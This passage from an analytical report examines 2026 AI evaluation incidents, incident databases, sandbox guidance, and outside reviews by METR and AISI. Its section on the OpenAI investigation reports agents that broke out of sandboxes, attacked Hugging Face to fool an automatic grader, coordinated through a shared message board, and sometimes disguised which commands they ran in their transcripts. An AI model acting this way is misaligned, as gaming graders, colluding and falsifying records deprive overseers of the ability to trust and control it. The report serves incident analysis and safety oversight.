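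Confidential channels for AI incidents also have gaps in what they accept. The non-profit MITRE runs one that takes reports of model tampering, voice cloning and other malicious acts, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. If a contractor leaves a connection open by mistake, its customers might not think to report it there because the contractor did not act maliciously.

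A reasonable compromise would be to publish within days which component is affected, how to check for the fault and the state of the repair, while keeping the victims' identities, the transcripts and details of unreleased models confidential. Contractors would object to being named before an investigation had finished, so the first notice could describe the fault without assigning blame, as a software advisory does. That would have suited the Irregular case, in which the companies still disagree about who misunderstood whom.

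### What the counts can show

Irregular describes its fault as a single underlying issue. AIID's page on the contractor links it to six incidents, the OECD has at least six entries, and the companies' own figures add up to nine. Each count follows its own rule, so comparing or adding two databases' incident totals can be very misleading.

Trends within one database are also hard to read. AIID added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, compared with 109 in the previous three months, according to Atherton's roundup for that period, and 108 in the one before it. The latest rise is 36 per cent. Without the 15 incidents from Kosovo it would be 22 per cent:

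(148 − 15) ÷ 109 ≈ 1.22

This correction is rough because the earlier periods may contain similar research projects. Some of the new entries also describe events from several years ago. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that AIID's totals for past years keep changing as editors add to them, so the count for the most recent year is likely to be too low at first.

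The OECD's total can even fall. Its site showed 17,629 incidents and hazards, then about 17,048 a few days later. The Anti-Corruption Report put the monitor's growth in 2025 at about 330 entries a month, so the drop equals nearly two months of additions. The OECD may have improved the data by merging duplicates, but a researcher who compared the two totals would see a sudden decline in AI incidents.

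The OECD also shows incidents as a percentage of all AI news, to adjust for growing press coverage, and it reports that this share has fallen. But more stories about AI companies' profits would lower the percentage even if no system became safer. A better denominator for testing accidents would be the number of test runs, which most laboratories do not publish.

Press attention also varies by company. Anthropic's first three incidents have 16 reports each in AIID, though these are largely the same articles, while Google's three break-ins share one report. Anthropic disclosed early, gave many details and published a long follow-up, while Google confirmed its case after most of the news had passed. Judging severity by the number of reports would make Google's incidents seem unimportant.

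According to MIT slides published by NIST, most incidents of harm from AI go unreported, so the totals in incident databases are best treated as minimums. An entry can prove that a kind of failure has happened, and several entries with the same supplier or cause give other laboratories good reason to check their own systems. A low count for one developer is much weaker evidence that its tests are safe.

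## Common standards and outside reviews

After an accident at one laboratory, a common standard can get every other laboratory to check for the same problem before its next test, and an outside reviewer can see whether they did. Frontier AI laboratories had a few standards and outside reviews before July 2026. They have more now, but most are voluntary.

### Guidance that existed before July 2026

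Much of the published guidance came from AISI, which released its sandboxing toolkit on 7 August 2025, nearly a year before the incidents. Testers can use the toolkit's three isolation scales to describe a sandbox, including what it can reach over the network. If Irregular and its customers had exchanged a description like this for each test, they might have noticed that they disagreed about internet access. Someone would still have had to test the machines, because a description records the intended setup, which may differ from the actual one.

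In April 2026 AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox on its own research platform to see what the agent could learn about its surroundings. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who its human operator was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

AISI's Engineering Playbook followed in June. It describes the platform behind AISI's evaluations and links to open-source code for parts of it. A researcher can take a single component, and a new institute can use the Playbook's five layers to plan a complete platform, which AISI describes as "building their own AISI". The Playbook makes AISI's good engineering easier to copy, but that engineering did not prevent an accident at AISI five weeks later, which began with a decision about internet access.

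Public AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). They finished their first best-practice document in July, and AISI announced it on 23 July, the day Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks with automatic grading to read the test items where possible, compare the automatic grades with human judgments on a representative sample, and record every change they make to the procedure.

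The document excludes agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools over many steps, and refers readers to NIST, METR and others for advice on them, including how to configure a sandbox. NAAIMES expects new evaluators to start with simpler automated tests, so it was reasonable to cover those first. But the 2026 break-ins all happened in agentic tests. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will focus particularly on agentic abilities in its next guidance.

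### New guidance after the incidents

On 12 October AISI proposed a broader effort to work with AI companies on developing the controls it considers most urgent. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out these controls. It argues that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. The results of this work could later inform formal technical standards, but AISI is not seeking to make anything compulsory.

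A month later the Australian government's cyber security website published *Securing AI testing environments*. It covers the situation in which most of the 2026 accidents happened: a test of hacking ability in which a model can run code or reach a network, often with its usual safeguards reduced or switched off. The guidance is mainly for the senior managers who authorise such tests. It recommends that they:

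- work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access;
- limit permissions and use short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke;
- rehearse an emergency shutdown;
- fix vulnerabilities and apply the lessons of earlier incidents.

It also warns against relying only on prompts or on a model's own safeguards.

Anthropic's rules for outside testers are narrower but easier to enforce. Its partners must meet them before running an unreleased model without cyber safeguards, so a contractor that fails to comply can lose the work. The rules do not bind a contractor that works only for other laboratories.

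Irregular promised a white paper on safer testing but does not appear to have published it. OpenAI said it would bring laboratories and evaluators together, but it does not appear to have announced any result.

The table compares some of the published recommendations with the failures of 2026.

| Recommended control | Source | Failure it might have prevented | Why it might not have worked |
|---|---|---|---|
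| Describe what the sandbox can reach | AISI's toolkit | Irregular's open connection | The machine may not match the description |
| Work out how an agent could misuse its access | Australian guidance | AISI's attacks on real people | AISI had already judged this risk, but for weaker models |
| Limited permissions and short-lived credentials | Australian guidance | Part of OpenAI's package-server failure | The models also exploited unknown flaws |
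| Rehearsed emergency shutdown | Australian guidance | None, though it could limit the damage | OpenAI's staff chose to let the June run continue |
| Keep benchmark answers private | NAAIMES | Kimi K3's copied answers | The answers were already public |
| Read test items beforehand | NAAIMES | Some of OpenAI's impossible tasks | It can be hard to tell that a task is impossible |

Several of these controls depend on someone anticipating the right kind of problem. For example, an engineer reviewing OpenAI's package server in May might have limited what agents could install without imagining that they would use the server to message one another.

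### The investigation at OpenAI

The August investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the most detailed outside review of a testing failure so far. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain that OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July. They returned on 5 and 6 August to ask how OpenAI had put the data together and to run more experiments. After they told OpenAI that the records were incomplete, it gave them a fuller set, and they came back on 15 and 16 August. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, its findings would have been based on weaker evidence.

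OpenAI also chose the period to be reviewed and the seven questions that the researchers would answer. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. According to Wijk and colleagues, the period formally began on 26 June, but virtually all the transcripts they reviewed were from 7 July or later. The agreed dates therefore included the monitoring alert of 27 June, after which OpenAI's staff let the run continue, but almost none of the transcripts reviewed were from that time.

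The researchers found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. They could already generate the correct answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* had earlier given the goal as stealing test solutions instead.

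A laboratory that knew only the earlier explanation might have moved its answer files somewhere safer. The corrected explanation gives it a reason to look for impossible tasks and to check whether its models are trying to tamper with the grader.

The review also found that the transcripts used in such investigations can be misleading. In about 7 per cent of those that the researchers evaluated, an agent had made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. All the examples they saw were small in scale. Still, a laboratory that searches old transcripts usually assumes that they are accurate, so it has good reason to compare them with network logs that the model cannot edit. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in its own four incidents.

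Other parts of OpenAI's account remain unchecked. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's internal systems, OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned repairs. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm it. They also knew their data left out a small fraction of the agents' messages and activity.

There was too much material to read by hand. If three people had divided 1,300 transcripts equally over six days on site, each would have had to read about 72 a day:

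1,300 ÷ (3 × 6) ≈ 72

That is less than seven minutes per transcript in an eight-hour day, and each one was extremely long, so the researchers relied on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI did not pay METR for the work but supplied free use of its models, and the researchers used about $400,000 worth. A smaller evaluator without such credits would find it very hard to repeat the analysis.

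OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published review. The private version had more than 100 excerpts from the models' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. Wijk and colleagues wrote that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The investigators also worried that a harsh review might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. They acknowledged that this worry had affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions. Readers can reasonably trust the findings that depend on transcripts, bearing in mind that a company can decline to invite the same people next time.

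### Access and the right to publish

METR's work at OpenAI was one of several reviews it carried out in 2026. Its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, the same four developers that Irregular's fault affected. At least one of the break-ins had already happened by then, but the review did not check contractors' test machines.

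In the autumn, METR published three reviews about Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) commented on one part of the company's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered another. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's investigation of the break-ins was separate from these three reviews, which together show how the terms of a review affect what the public learns.

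| Review | Evidence METR received | Company's power over the text | How the company used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident, August | Agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts | Redaction | Limited direct excerpts and some figures |
| Misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal report only | Redaction and veto | No redactions |
| Automated research section, November | A private version of the report and other internal data | Redaction | METR described the important redactions |
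| Speed of AI research, November | Extensive internal data | Redaction | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The review with the least access was the only one that Anthropic could have blocked outright, and Anthropic removed nothing from it. When METR saw much more, Anthropic had more to remove. Anthropic said its removals were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on hidden evidence. Readers of such a review can learn METR's conclusions but often can't reproduce its reasoning.

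A reviewer that depends on a company can still disagree with it. Anthropic judged that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and METR agreed. But METR thought the models could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement is only modest evidence of METR's independence, since METR supported the company's main conclusion.

The review of Anthropic's break-ins should have broader access than the one at OpenAI. METR may look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, but Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. The review was useful before METR reached any conclusion, because Anthropic discovered its fourth incident while collecting the transcripts. METR does not appear to have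 published its findings yet.

METR is also due to review AISI's July accident. In October, AISI published its own examination of Mythos 5's behaviour. METR would add a view from outside both AISI, which ran the test, and the company that made the model. It would not be a complete outsider, because AISI had helped it adopt some of the sandbox software that AISI uses.

### How much access evaluators need

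Outside evaluators often get much less access in ordinary pre-release evaluations than METR had at OpenAI. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Evaluators also had inconsistent access to models and limited information about them, some of which they could not verify.

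The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels.

| Level | What an evaluator can do with the model | Information from the developer | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, black-box | Send requests and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update or a model that poses little risk |
| 2, grey-box | Also see some of the model's internal workings | Substantial | A significant rise in ability |
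| 3, white-box | Examine all the internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A very large rise in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

An evaluator with too little time may miss a dangerous ability, or may mistake a fault in the test for such an ability. More access can correct both errors. The longest schedules that Charnock and colleagues describe exceed 20 working days, which would leave time to debug a test and run it again.

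These levels mainly help an evaluator judge a model. To find an open connection like Irregular's, a reviewer needs to run commands on the test machines, read the outgoing network records and compare the settings with the contract. A reviewer with full access to Claude but none to the contractor's systems could easily have missed it.

Developers have security reasons to limit access. An evaluator could leak a way past a safeguard or details of how a model works. A paper from the British defence think tank RUSI (2026) drew on 39 experts, including some from frontier laboratories, to match types of access with their risks and ways to reduce them. Charnock and colleagues think confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and audit trails can probably keep such risks manageable.

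They also warn that an evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. This could expose trade secrets, but it would also be the quickest way to warn everyone about a fault in a shared test. Companies could protect their secrets and still allow such warnings by adding an exception to their confidentiality agreements. The exception would let a reviewer report a dangerous test setting to any developer that might have it, without describing the model that revealed it.

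### Losing access, and making reviews compulsory

Even a well-established evaluator can lose its access quickly. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies". According to Kelly, it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

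Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the restriction lasted 17 days before AISI regained access. But AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it depends on the companies' goodwill and, in this case, on another government's. It can test a model after release like any other customer, but the product's filters may then hide some of what the model can do.

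The delay was reportedly due to the order of government testing, and there is no sign that AISI's July accident caused it. The effect on shared weaknesses could be the same either way, because without AISI fewer organisations examine each model before release, and those that remain are more likely to use similar methods and work under the same government.

A UK House of Commons select committee, which cannot change the law itself, has since pointed to the lack of legal powers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, includes access to models, independent verification of safety claims and enforceable containment among the gaps in the UK's approach.

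Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Under this requirement, developers cannot avoid scrutiny by choosing not to invite outside reviewers.

A yearly check could still miss a fault that lasts for months. The known break-ins through Irregular's machines took place between January and July. If the connection was open for that whole period, about seven months at most, an audit on a random date would have had this chance of falling within it:

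7 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.58

The auditor would also have had to test a contractor's machines. An annual audit is better for finding out whether a company routinely checks its contractors, because an auditor can notice a missing procedure on any date. Whether the Illinois audits help with faults like this will depend on how closely auditors examine testing as well as written policies.

### Standards and reviewers as a common cause

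A shared standard can spread a mistake as easily as a shared contractor can. AISI described open internet access and disabled filters as common practice in its field, and Anthropic also says it is standard to run cyber evaluations without the safeguards used in released models. If evaluators had written down their best practice in June 2026, they might well have recommended the settings that contributed to AISI's accident in July.

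Good advice about measurement can lead testers to take the same risks. NAAIMES recommends that a test reflect the conditions of real use as far as is practical, and that evaluators draw out a model's full abilities. Both recommendations make sense for getting an accurate score, but in a hacking test, following them can mean giving the model internet access and switching off the filters. Measurement standards therefore need to be paired with containment standards, or a tester could make the test more dangerous by following the advice carefully.

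Some proposals would have evaluators share more tools and standards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Inspect could become the standard testing software for laboratories, public bodies and private firms. AISI would help set requirements for sensitive uses, and the UK's national accreditation service could certify the firms that met them. This would reduce costs for new firms and let them hire staff already trained on the same tools. More firms would make the market less dependent on Irregular and METR. But the new firms might all miss the same problems, and a flaw in Inspect would affect more evaluators.

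The evaluators already overlap. AISI has published research with Irregular on how much computing power evaluators should give models in hacking tests. METR is the named reviewer of incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, and it had reviewed all four developers that used Irregular's faulty tests. Even if METR's staff do excellent work at each organization, any kind of problem they tend to overlook could go unnoticed at all of them.

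Hiring a different reviewer for each laboratory makes a shared fault more likely to be found, but it can also leave some laboratories unaware of it. Suppose four laboratories have the same fault, and any competent reviewer has a 70 per cent chance of spotting it. One reviewer working for all four will find it at every laboratory or at none. Four reviewers working independently will almost certainly find it somewhere, because the chance that they all miss it is 0.3⁴, or about 0.008. But if each may tell only their own client, the chance that all four laboratories learn of it is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, compared with 0.7 for the shared reviewer.

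| Arrangement | No laboratory learns of the fault | All four learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer for all four | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Four reviewers who keep their findings confidential | 0.008 | 0.24 |
| Four reviewers who can warn every laboratory | 0.008 | 0.99 |

Different reviewers are clearly better than a common reviewer only when they can share a warning. If they cannot, a common reviewer is more than twice as likely to get the fault fixed everywhere. The figures for four reviewers are also optimistic, because reviewers who have similar training and use the same AI tools to read transcripts will tend to miss the same things. A more varied group would include, for example, a network engineer, a specialist in model behaviour and someone who reads the contracts.

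### Rules about results

A standard can preserve variety by specifying a result and leaving the method open. For example, it could require that a model in a sealed test not reach any outside address. Each laboratory could then build its own sandbox, and a reviewer could test them all in the same way. If the standard instead required a particular sandbox, every laboratory would share that sandbox's flaws.

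Before the test, the reviewer would run a command inside the sandbox to try to reach several outside addresses. Irregular's machines would have failed this check, and Frontier Security's would have failed too if the reviewer had tried GitHub. OpenAI's might have passed, because its models had to exploit a flaw to get out. The reviewer would also record outgoing traffic until the test ended, which could have revealed the OpenAI models' escape as it happened.

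This rule has gaps too. It would not have caught OpenAI's agents exchanging messages inside the package server, because those messages did not need to leave the permitted system. It also would not have applied to AISI's test, which was open to the internet by design. An open test would need a rule that the model may not act against anyone who has not agreed to take part. A reviewer cannot verify that with a single command, so someone with the authority to stop the model has to watch what it does while it runs.

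Enforcing such a rule is harder than writing it, because a laboratory that seals its tests and waits for a reviewer may release its model later than a rival that does neither. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, told Axios that the industry needs minimum standards and rules "enforced uniformly and fairly". A large customer can impose rules on its own contractors, as Anthropic has, but only a government or an agreement among the main developers could bind the whole industry. Either would need a way to change the rules quickly, because a rule can seem reasonable at first, as AISI's decision to allow internet access did, and later need changing.
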